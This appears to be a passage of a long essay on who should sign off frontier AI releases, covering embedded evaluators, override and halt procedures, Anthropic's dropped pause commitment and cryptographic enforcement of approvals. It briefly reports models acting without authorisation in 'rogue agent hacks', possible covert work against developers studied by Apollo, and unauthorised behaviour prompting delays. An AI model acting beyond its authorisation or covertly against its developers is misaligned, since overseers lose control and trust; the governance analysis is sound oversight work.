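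Approvers also need enough time to read the evidence. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Approvers with two evenings to read a long file will also be tempted to delegate the reading to AI. If they all used the same model, especially the one under review, its errors could mislead all of them.

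A rule can set a minimum reading period, say five working days for an update and ten for a new frontier model. The period should begin when the file is complete and restart after any significant change. Otherwise, the product team could send an early draft and add the bad results on the last day. The company should also not announce a launch date until the approvers have signed. Marketing staff will dislike this, and competitors may announce first. Lawyers and engineers can reduce the delay by preparing the launch while the approvers read.

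### What OpenAI's directors were not told

In a podcast in May 2024, the former OpenAI director Helen Toner said that the board had not known in advance about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and had learned of it on Twitter. She said that the chief executive, Sam Altman, hadn't told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also accused him of giving the board inaccurate information on several occasions about the company's few formal safety processes.

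Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board, said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues. He pointed to the WilmerHale review, which had found that safety concerns did not cause Altman's removal. Taylor and his fellow director Larry Summers wrote in *The Economist* that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Altman said he disagreed with Toner's recollection of events.

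Taylor and Summers explained why ChatGPT might not have seemed to need the board's attention. Their explanation is compatible with Toner's claim that the board had not heard about it, and Shivon Zilis's testimony about the board's "extreme concern" supports that claim.

Toner's allegation about safety processes is more serious for anyone designing a sign-off rule. A director will eventually notice that nobody told her about a famous product, but if she is given a false list of safety checks, she has no reason to look further and may approve a release because of it. Toner reportedly discovered that the Deployment Safety Board had approved only one of three changes to GPT-4, which suggests that a director has to see the original decision to catch such an error. A rule could require every reviewing body to send its decisions directly to the approvers rather than through the chief executive's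 office.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators used to have very little access or freedom to speak. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements, with no formal expectation that the work would inform release decisions. As recently as June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published about its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

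On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to bringing in "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. The six are kept separate from METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say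 publicly that a redaction goes too far, without revealing what it covers.

Anthropic reserves these terms for the highest of its three tiers of evaluators. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's permission to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without permission, subject to the same kind of redactions. So far, only METR is in the third tier.

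OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Another, Transluce, will check OpenAI's own tests. The table sets out the terms of these agreements and two of Anthropic's, as the companies, the evaluators and the press have described them.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on access | Publication |
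|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | No customer data or legally privileged material; model architecture usually excluded | No company veto; narrow redactions that METR can contest in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Whatever Anthropic grants for the task | Needs Anthropic's approval |
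| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | That run only, though METR sets its own priorities within it | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
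| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; pre-approved models, documents and researchers | Nothing public about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, using interpretability | "Deep access", not further defined | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some findings |

Critics immediately said that OpenAI's terms fell short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.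 OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The critics are right about the gap. An employee can walk over to a colleague's desk or follow an argument on Slack, and find things that nobody thought to list for her. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than METR proposed. As thezvi points out, none of the four organizations is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is what someone concerned with sign-off would most want to know. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It may come closer to answering that, because it is meant to include information on how test results affect release decisions.

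Anthropic's terms are considerably better on paper, but a company can still use redactions to withhold important evidence. On 5 November, METR published a report on how far AI had sped up Anthropic's research, based on about eleven weeks of access to internal data. (Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work was separate from the embedded evaluators, so its terms may differ.) METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. An earlier Anthropic document had given 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains, so access did change the estimate. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like.

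McCandlish accepted this in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would show competitors how to go faster too. That is a fair reason to keep the evidence from the public, but not from approvers, who already have a duty of confidentiality. A sign-off rule could require every evaluator to send their full report directly to the approvers before the vote.

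The evaluators' independence is also in doubt, since the developers choose them. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially, yet Clubic reports that it is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for the first phase of another evaluation project. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but developers give it access to models and free use of them, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among those who consider METR too close to Anthropic because both come out of the AI safety movement. METR had commitments of around $71 million from its latest fundraising round in August, so it could probably withstand losing a developer's goodwill, but its work would be much harder without access to models, which the developers can take away.

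These evaluators can make a danger harder to ignore, but none of the published terms lets any of them block a release. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI described outside evaluations as additional evidence for its claims about capabilities and safeguards. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who wrote after the November report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic did not answer immediately. McCandlish said it would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the policy.

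A company could require an evaluator's consent before a release. The evaluator would then be an approver, with the same problems of appointment and removal as the others. It would also share the blame for any release that went wrong, which might make it less candid about past mistakes. For now, it seems better to have evaluators inform the approvers, with a guaranteed hearing before the vote, as long as some approvers are willing to refuse approval.

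### When staff go to the approvers directly

An engineer who watched a test fail often knows more about it than any evaluator. If she can raise the problem only with her manager, the manager decides whether the approvers hear of it. Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff report violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Because that officer was one of the two approvers, the policy also called for a way to take complaints about the officer to a board member. In February 2026, Anthropic expanded its reporting channels and added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal option is sensible because someone unsure whether a rule has been broken may never file a formal complaint.

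People also have to believe that using the channel is safe. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, OpenAI had clauses until May 2024 that required employees to stay silent and allowed it to take back stock options, and Altman said it had removed them. In autumn 2026, the company dismissed three safety employees who had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. thezvi says the ostensible reason was that they shared information inappropriately while working with an outside group. OpenAI may have had good grounds, but its remaining staff will think harder before they tell an outsider anything. Whistleblower protection laws help people who go outside the company, and a good internal channel should reduce the need to do so.

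When staff have no trusted channel for raising concerns, they make their own. In 2023, Ilya Sutskever sent OpenAI's independent directors a 52-page memo criticising Altman. He later testified that he sent it using a form of disappearing email. He also said he hadn't shown it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make such discussions disappear. Much of the material came from Mira Murati, and Sutskever hadn't checked it with the other people involved. The directors got information they would not have got from the chief executive, but it was one-sided and they acted on it within weeks. A formal channel should send each complaint to all the approvers at the same time, then let the people it criticises answer in writing, with enough time for both steps before the vote.

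Before each vote, someone outside the product team could also ask everyone who worked on the tests, "Do you know of anything the approvers should see that isn't in the file?" The approvers would see the answers unedited. Most people would write "no", and some would complain about their workload. But a person who would never start a complaint may well answer a direct question, and anyone who knew of a failed test would have to lie in writing to hide it. Anonymous answers protect people less than they seem to, because in a team of six the details usually reveal who wrote them. Someone worried about being identified could instead tell an embedded evaluator, if the company's terms allow the two of them to talk in private.

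## Handling deadlock, emergencies, overrides and changes to the rule

Independent, well-informed approvers can still deadlock a release. One may be on holiday when the release file arrives, and another may refuse every model she sees. The rule should settle these cases in advance, because once a launch is waiting, people will argue for whichever answer gives the result they want.

### The wait for signatures

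Suppose three approvers must all agree and each takes three days on average to answer. If they read the file one after another, the company waits nine days on average. If they all start at once, it waits only for the slowest, which takes 5.5 days on average if their response times are independent and follow an exponential distribution, in which most answers come quickly and a few take very long. The first answer arrives after an average of 1 day, the second 1.5 days later and the last 3 days after that.

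More generally, if everyone approves and each takes *m* days on average, the expected wait for *k* approvals out of *n* is

*T* = *m* × [1/*n* + 1/(*n* − 1) + … + 1/(*n* − *k* + 1)]

A 4-of-5 rule takes 3.85 days on average, less than a 3-of-3 rule, because the company doesn't have to wait for the slowest approver. Requiring all five takes 6.85 days. Some decisions take much longer. Three approvers reading at the same time have about a 10% chance of taking more than ten days, and a 35% chance if they read in turn.

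Real approvers' times are probably less independent than this, since they may all be waiting for the same missing test result. If they always finished together, three parallel reviews would take only three days. A minimum reading period would raise all these figures.

A week's delay matters more when competitors are close. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Waiting 5.5 days for signatures is about an eighth of six weeks, and some of the wait overlaps with work the launch needs anyway.

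### Silence, absence and ties

Treating silence as consent keeps slow reviews from delaying releases, but it counts people who haven't finished reading as having approved. With the reading times above and a five-day deadline, each approver has a 19% chance of still reading when the deadline passes, so 47% of releases would include at least one approval inferred from silence. An executive could raise that share by sending the file just before a holiday such as Christmas.

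If silence counts as a no, an approver can block a release without giving a reason, and an approver's illness can delay a safe model. A reasonable compromise is to hold the model back but pass the vote to a deputy if the approver misses the deadline. The deputy should receive the file on the first day, so that reading it doesn't add another week.

Whoever appoints the approver should also appoint the deputy, well before any particular release. Otherwise, the chief executive could schedule the vote for a week when the head of safety is away and choose the stand-in. Deputies need the same protection from dismissal as approvers, and nobody should cast two votes.

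The rule should require a fixed number of approvals, regardless of how many members attend. Suppose a committee of seven can meet with only four members and decides by a majority of those present. If only four attend, three people can approve a release. If the rule always requires four approvals, an empty seat makes a release harder to approve, which gives executives a reason to fill it.

Requiring a fixed number of approvals also settles ties. If a committee of four needs three approvals and splits evenly, the release fails. Giving the chair a casting vote would break the deadlock, but it would let the chair and one ally release a model over two objections.

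### The case for one accountable decider

OpenAI avoids deadlock by letting its leadership make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Under Appendix B of its *Preparedness Framework*, the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", meaning that it cannot delay a decision by prolonging debate.

There are serious arguments for letting one person decide. A head of security sees the security risk clearly, but somebody has to weigh it against everything else the company and its customers would gain or lose. One person can do that in an afternoon. If the release harms people, everyone knows whom to blame, whereas five signers can each say they relied on the other four.

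A single leader can also defend unpopular caution in public. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei answered a critic by listing nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. He wrote that holding back the Mythos models had probably lost the company much of a several-month lead. A committee seems unlikely to write such a post. But Amodei chose which decisions to list, and a chief executive is unlikely to include the ones he regrets.

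Blame also comes too late if the company has published the weights, and anyone who wants to influence a single decider has to sway only one person. Much of the argument for a single decider is about delay, which a deadline can prevent without removing the veto. OpenAI's clause does more than prevent delay, because it lets the chief executive decide before the SAG has met.

Under a veto with a deadline, an approver must approve or refuse a release within, say, ten working days of receiving the complete file. If she refuses, she must name the problem and what would fix it. She can still block the release this way, but not stall it by asking for more meetings.

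A deadline doesn't help when an approver refuses promptly and is wrong, or wants something in return for her signature. The company needs an override for those cases. The mildest version lets the chief executive proceed if he writes down his reasons, sends them to every director with the refusal, and waits 72 hours. He still decides alone, and the directors can't later claim they didn't know. But if they do nothing, the release goes ahead. That may be acceptable for a service the company can switch off, but it is too weak for publishing weights.

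If a decision can't be reversed, the rule could require two separate bodies to agree to the override. In the table's example, the approvers have blocked a release, and the company has seven directors, including the chief executive, and an outside trust with five trustees. Each body decides by a majority of its members.

| Who can overrule the refusal | Fewest people needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
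| Chief executive | 1 | The approvers are really advisers |
| Chief executive, in writing, 72 hours after telling the board | 1 | Directors may not act in time |
| Board | 4 | The chief executive may have chosen the directors |
| Board and trust | 7 | The two bodies may share a common cause |

Anthropic's trust can elect a majority of the directors, so an override that needed approval from both the trust and the board would provide less independence than one might expect from the number seven. It would still require more people to sign off on the decision.

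### One person to stop, several to restart

Emergencies are the usual reason for giving one person a lot of power. OpenAI has a fast track for risks of severe harm that develop quickly, for example when the company learns something new about a model's safety. The SAG handles the report urgently, and its chair works with leadership on an immediate response.

The rule should limit what can be released as an emergency. If a filter has a flaw, an update that quickly fixes it makes people safer, so two approvers could release it on condition that the full group reviews it within a week. A competitor's launch isn't a reason to skip the approvals, even if it feels like an emergency to the sales team.

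Stopping a model needs far fewer people than releasing one. Suppose five people monitor the model and each takes three hours on average to assess an alert. By the same formula as before, the first reaches a conclusion after 36 minutes and the fourth after 3 hours and 51 minutes. Requiring four people to stop the model instead of one would therefore leave it running for more than three extra hours, during which it might be breaking into somebody's network.

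OpenAI's Control Room, with its 35-second stop, already provides the technical means for this. According to IT之家, the control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research project having its own off switch.

People take much longer than 35 seconds to decide to press the button. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes the procedure as of August 2026. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Nearly an hour could therefore pass before anyone presses the button. The default is still a good one, because a team that can't decide should pause.

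Restarting a run should be harder than stopping it. While a run is halted, expensive computers stand idle, and everyone whose project depends on them has an incentive to believe the problem is solved. The person who stopped the run will feel most of that pressure, so the decision to restart shouldn't be hers alone.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI restarted its work piece by piece. It had stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Help Net Security reports that the company later restored a more restricted way of running code and assessed workloads one at a time, giving priority to safety research. Many workloads stayed paused until engineers had moved them to better-protected environments. This is more careful than switching everything back on at once, but it can also turn one visible decision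 into hundreds of small ones, each perhaps made by somebody who wants that workload running again.

IT之家's account of the September pause doesn't identify who can trigger the Control Room or who agreed to the restart. The omission about the restart matters more, because almost any competent engineer could safely have the power to stop a run.

A company that requires four of its five approvers to sign off on a release could let any approver, or the security engineer on duty, halt a run for up to 72 hours. Two approvers could extend the halt, since two can already block a release. After an extension, four would have to agree to restart the run. To prevent abuse, nobody could halt the same run twice on the same evidence.

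Public services need more care, because customers may be using the model in a hospital or to defend a network. The first step could be to switch off only the dangerous function, such as internet access.

### When a competitor lowers its standards

Companies also need to decide who can relax their standards when a competitor behaves badly. OpenAI's clause for this case requires its relaxed safeguards to stay more protective than the competitor's, and OpenAI promises to share information that supports the comparison. The clause doesn't assign the decision, so under Appendix B it would fall to the chief executive.

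Suppose OpenAI's filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests and a competitor releases a similar model whose filter blocks 70%. OpenAI could drop to 75% and still be more protective. If another developer released one that blocked 40%, OpenAI could drop to 45%. The least careful developer would set the minimum for everyone who had such a clause. OpenAI's other main condition, that the change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, is supposed to prevent this, but it gets easier to meet as other companies' safeguards get weaker, because a user who wants dangerous help can already find it elsewhere.

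Anthropic broadened its equivalent clause over time. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent global catastrophe. The second version covered any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to regulate.

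Version 3.0, from February 2026, adds a requirement that both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) approve the Risk Report if Anthropic decides to proceed partly because its model adds little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. This gives the trust a veto in this one case. The veto is useful here because executives find it very persuasive that competitors are doing the same thing. An executive could avoid the veto by arguing that the model is safe in absolute terms, so the approvers need to see which argument the report depends on.

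### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

The same version removed Anthropic's best-known promise on 24 February 2026. The company had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would have to pause. Some of the strictest protections, including security against theft by hostile states, are now recommendations for the whole industry.

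Anthropic's main reason was that the risk depends on what every developer does. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful companies would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive work or a pause.

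That second reason amounts to a company admitting that its own rule gave people a motive to shade the evidence. Removing the penalty may lead people to record the evidence more honestly in the approval file, but it also deprives a cautious approver of her best argument. She can no longer say that the policy forbids the release, and has to persuade her colleagues that it is unwise.

Critics think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have caused a scandal and perhaps brought in regulators. Williams and Freund doubt that a report admitting high risk would cause the same reaction. A pause would also have shown other companies and governments that Anthropic took the danger seriously. Some people felt misled, since the company had let them believe the promise was firmer than the competitor clause made it. Others worry that developers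 who copied Anthropic's policy will now weaken their own.

Williams and Freund shared some of these concerns but were fairly sympathetic overall. They had never thought a pause was likely. They think that keeping the promise and then using the competitor clause to escape it would have encouraged Anthropic to understate how much risk its model added. They prefer that Anthropic retreated openly, especially since existing protections stayed in place and the new reports cover some internal models. They also point out that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work.

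On balance, their case for honesty is strong, but it justifies dropping a promise only if the company would not have kept it, and nobody outside the company can know that. The people who decided that the promise was unrealistic worked for the company it was meant to restrain, so the procedure for changing it matters a great deal.

Under version 2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved them in consultation with the LTBT. So the change needed the directors' consent, although a release did not. The LTBT could elect and remove directors but couldn't veto the change. Williams and Freund don't report how the directors voted or what the trustees advised.

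### Amending the rule

A group that can't get a release approved may be able to change the approval rule instead. If a release needs four of five approvers but three can amend the rule, the effective threshold is three, because those three can lower the requirement to three and then approve the release themselves.

Changing the rule should therefore take at least as many people as the strictest decision it governs. This requirement doesn't help if one person can make that decision alone. At OpenAI, the SAG reviews proposed changes to the *Preparedness Framework* and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the standard decision process. The chief executive or his designee can thus change the rule as easily as approve a release, unless the board reverses the decision.

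Amendments that don't change the list of approvers can matter just as much. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* because it didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and moved it to other policies. That may well have been right, but it also meant that the framework no longer required the SAG to assess how persuasive a model was before launch.

Anthropic's version 3.0 removed the lower of two thresholds for automating AI research, the point at which a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model had reached that threshold, Anthropic would have had to write an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Two weeks before the removal, the company said it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold of this kind. A rewrite of that size takes much longer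 than two weeks, so the announcement probably didn't prompt the removal. But a company can avoid the suspicion that it changed a rule to suit a model by judging every model under the rule that applied when its review began.

It would also help if a company sent the exact text of an amendment to the approvers and staff, and published it, 30 days before it takes effect. Telling staff is useful because engineers often know which clause is about to get in the company's way. The notice period would also delay good amendments, such as Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give the LTBT a say over external reviews, so the approvers could be allowed to waive it unanimously. If a new danger appears during the notice period, any approver can halt the model without waiting for an amendment.

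Approvers shouldn't have the only say over amendments, because they could protect a bad rule that gives them power. Requiring a majority of both the board and the approvers would prevent either group from rewriting the rule alone. The drawback is that a clumsy rule may take longer to fix.

### Who held back the models of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work on their best models several times in 2026. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) reported one of the less familiar cases, a pause of several weeks after two incidents in which Anthropic's models acted without authorisation or caused similar concern. The table gives the length of each delay and what the company was waiting for.

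| When | What the company held back | For how long | What it was waiting for |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment | Two weeks | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
| August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Open-ended at the time | Results from smaller runs and more evidence of alignment |
| Reported in early September | Anthropic's training of some unreleased models | Several weeks | — |
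| From 20 September | OpenAI's training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | — |
| 28 September | OpenAI's release of GPT‑6.1 Astra | — | A better balance between capability and unauthorised behaviour |
| 30 November | Anthropic's early training of its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |
| 30 November | Anthropic's general release of some frontier models | Open-ended | Better detection and prevention of misuse |

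The reports on GPT‑6.1 Astra come closest to showing how a decision was made. They trace the halt to concerns among OpenAI's researchers, who are advisers at most. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* doesn't report whether the SAG or the board took part.

Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports two separate decisions that Anthropic announced on 30 November, which headlines tended to merge. The company postponed the training of one model and the general release of others. Smaller research projects continued. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work.

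Amodei presented this as the company's own choice and said that no incident had prompted it. The accounts by Nolan, Lotz and Business Today don't mention a vote by the board, a demand from the LTBT or a refusal by anyone with a veto. Any of these could have happened in private, but the announcement isn't evidence that approvers forced the delay. It does show that Anthropic could slow down without the pause commitment it had dropped nine months earlier. But six weeks is much shorter than the delay the old promise might have required, since that pause could have lasted until the safeguards were good enough.

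The delay didn't obviously cost shareholders anything. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that the shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45. Amodei holds about 245 million shares and options, so his paper gain was roughly $3.6 billion. The rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because unconfirmed rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend.

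In January somebody will have to judge whether Anthropic has made enough progress to start training, while the new computers sit idle and competitors carry on. Anthropic could name that person or body now, and require a second person or body to agree before training starts.

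## Making a release impossible without the approvals

Even if Anthropic did require a second person's agreement before training starts in January, anyone with the right permissions could start the run without asking that person. Nearly all the rules described so far rely on people to follow them. A company can also build the rule into the systems that run its models, so that a model without the approvals never reaches a customer.

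An enforced rule prevents deliberate shortcuts and also honest mistakes, such as an engineer starting a release because he wrongly believes the last signature has come in. But it takes time to build and is less flexible than a written rule. If an approver loses her signing device on the day of an urgent fix, she might be able to agree by phone under a written rule, but an enforced one would delay the fix.

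### Tying a release to its approvals

Enforcement starts with identifying exactly what the approvers approved, and a model's name is too vague for that. In *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, Audrey Tang (2026), Taiwan's former digital minister, points out that the "Model 4.5" people use today may not be the one they use tomorrow. Tang wants developers to publish a hash with every version they deploy, as makers of operating systems do for their components.

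A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard procedure calculates from a file. One common procedure, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Anyone who repeats the calculation on the same file gets the same characters, but changing a single weight produces a completely different result.

Customers get more than the weights, and the same weights are much more dangerous without their filters. So the company should list everything the approvers relied on, calculate a hash for each item, and then hash the list. If *H* is the hash procedure, the release fingerprint might be

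*F* = *H*(*H*(weights), *H*(filters), *H*(instructions), *H*(permissions), *H*(users and end date))

A change to any item changes *F*. The test results in the approval file should also include the hash of the weights, so everyone can see whether the company tested the version it plans to release. Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run. The compressed weights have a different hash and may behave slightly differently, so the testers need to test them too.

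Each approver then signs the fingerprint *F* with a private key, a secret number stored on her own device. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. It is valid only for *F*, so an approval for the March version can't cover the April one.

The deployment system, which loads models onto servers and connects them to customers, recalculates *F* and checks the signatures. If either check fails, it doesn't load the model. The system has to repeat both checks whenever a server restarts or a setting changes, because a filter that was on at launch might be off an hour later. Anyone who can change the checks or the list of accepted keys can control releases, so changing either should require the same consent as amending the sign-off rule.

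The company also needs a log of approvals, refusals and releases that nobody can quietly rewrite. Each entry can include the hash of the one before:

*h*(*n*) = *H*(entry *n*, *h*(*n* − 1))

If someone alters entry 40 in a hash-chained log of 100 entries, the hashes of that entry and the 60 after it no longer match. A person with full control of the log could recalculate all 61 hashes, so someone else has to keep a copy of the latest one. For example, a director could receive it by email every evening.

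Routine maintenance complicates this requirement. In its safeguard plans of October 2024, Anthropic expected to update its filters regularly and to adjust a model's instructions when it couldn't fix a weakness straight away. If every such change needed four signatures, customers would wait longer for better filters. The approvers could approve a narrow class of changes in advance, such as any new filter that blocks at least as many dangerous requests as the old one on a fixed test, provided two security engineers sign for it. A filter could pass that test and still be worse in other ways, so the approvers should still see each change afterwards.

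### Three signatures out of five

The simplest way to enforce a 3-of-5 rule is to have the deployment system count ordinary signatures. A threshold signature enforces the same rule with one key, divided into five shares so that signing requires at least three of them.

The method builds on a scheme that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the secret key is 7. The company hides it in a curve,

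*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*²

and gives the approvers the heights of the curve at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Three points fix a curve of this kind, so any three approvers can work out where it starts. For the first three, the sum is 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Two approvers can't do this, because for any key they might guess, some curve of this kind passes through both their points. (Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, so that two shares give away nothing at all about the key.)

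Combining the shares would reveal the key to whoever did the sum, but the approvers can instead each use their own share and combine the results. Suppose the release fingerprint is 10 and a signature is the key times the fingerprint, or 7 × 10 = 70. The first three approvers each multiply their own share by 10 and send in 120, 210 and 340. The same sum gives the signature: 3 × 120 − 3 × 210 + 340 = 70. In this toy version, anyone could recover the key by dividing the signature by 10. Real schemes replace the multiplication with an operation that nobody knows a practical way to reverse.

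In many threshold schemes, the finished signature looks the same whichever three approvers took part. This protects the signers' privacy, but anyone investigating a release would want to know who approved it, so the company would have to record the participants separately. For a committee of five, ordinary signatures are probably better because each one identifies its signer.

Either kind of signature proves that somebody used at least three of the five keys on this exact fingerprint. It doesn't prove that the approvers held their own devices, read the approval file or felt free to refuse. Bybit's signers produced genuine signatures for a transfer they didn't understand. If a chief executive can dismiss three of the five approvers, those three may sign out of fear, and the system will still accept their signatures.

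Devices also break. A 3-of-5 rule still works after two approvers lose their keys, but a third loss would block every release, so the company needs a way to issue replacements. However, anyone who can issue a key without another person's consent can sign in an approver's name. Replacing a key should therefore require the consent of whoever appointed that approver, with notice to all the other approvers.

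### What developers say they enforce

OpenAI and Anthropic have both described multi-party controls, but for access to the weights rather than for release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company encrypts unreleased weights and protects them with multi-party approval and detailed logging. Only authorised staff can use an unreleased model through an interface, and the company limits how fast they can query it.

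Anthropic's October 2024 plans, which it described as non-binding, were more detailed. It planned to use multi-party authorisation and compulsory code review so that nobody had permanent, high-level access to the weights. Employees who needed access would have to confirm the request on a hardware device, give a reason and get approval, and their access would be temporary. Anthropic also planned to let only approved software run on staff computers. A deployment system that accepts only signed models applies the same idea to releases.

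In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard, the level of protection it was then preparing for its more dangerous models, had to withstand. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. This doesn't mean Anthropic removed the controls, but it no longer promised that they would stop a skilled employee acting alone. An enforced sign-off rule has to deal with people who have that much skill and more authority.

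OpenAI recommends write-once records for AI agents' transcripts. The Indian Express reports that the guidelines leave out both internal and external deployment, so the recommendation doesn't apply to releases.

None of these documents says that the company applies such controls to the release decision itself. OpenAI leaves that to the written procedure in Appendix B. Under the written rules, then, an OpenAI employee needs somebody else's approval to access the weights of an unreleased model, but the chief executive can release the model on his own authority. The companies may well have release checks that they haven't described. Software firms commonly require a colleague to review new code before it goes live, but the reviewer usually checks whether the code works.

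OpenAI's Control Room already enforces a stop order across many research projects at once, and the same infrastructure could probably run a signature check.

### Ronin's nine keys

Ronin is a cryptocurrency network built for the video game Axie Infinity. Its bridge held players' money while they used equivalent tokens in the game. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine validators, which are computers with signing keys. On 23 March 2022, thieves withdrew roughly $600 million with five valid signatures.

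Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, controlled four of the nine validators. A fifth belonged to the Axie DAO, an organisation linked to the game's community. In November 2021, when the network had more users than it could handle, the Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. When hackers, whom the FBI linked to North Korea, got into Sky Mavis's systems, they could obtain all five signatures through one company. Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later, after a user reported that he couldn't withdraw his money.

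The rule appeared to require five parties to agree, but the smallest deciding group was one organisation. In this case it decided without knowing it, whereas Bybit's signers at least took part. Sky Mavis responded by raising the threshold to eight of nine. Someone with the same five keys would need three more, but any two validators could block every withdrawal. Sky Mavis also set out to recruit more validators, which does more for independence than a higher threshold, as long as other organisations run them.

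An AI company could make the same mistake without noticing. If one IT department can reset the devices that hold all five approvers' keys, that department can produce all five signatures. An approver who leaves her device with an assistant during a busy month has let someone else sign for her, as the Axie DAO did. A company should count the people who can use each key and give every delegation an end date that the system enforces.

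### Emergency administrator access

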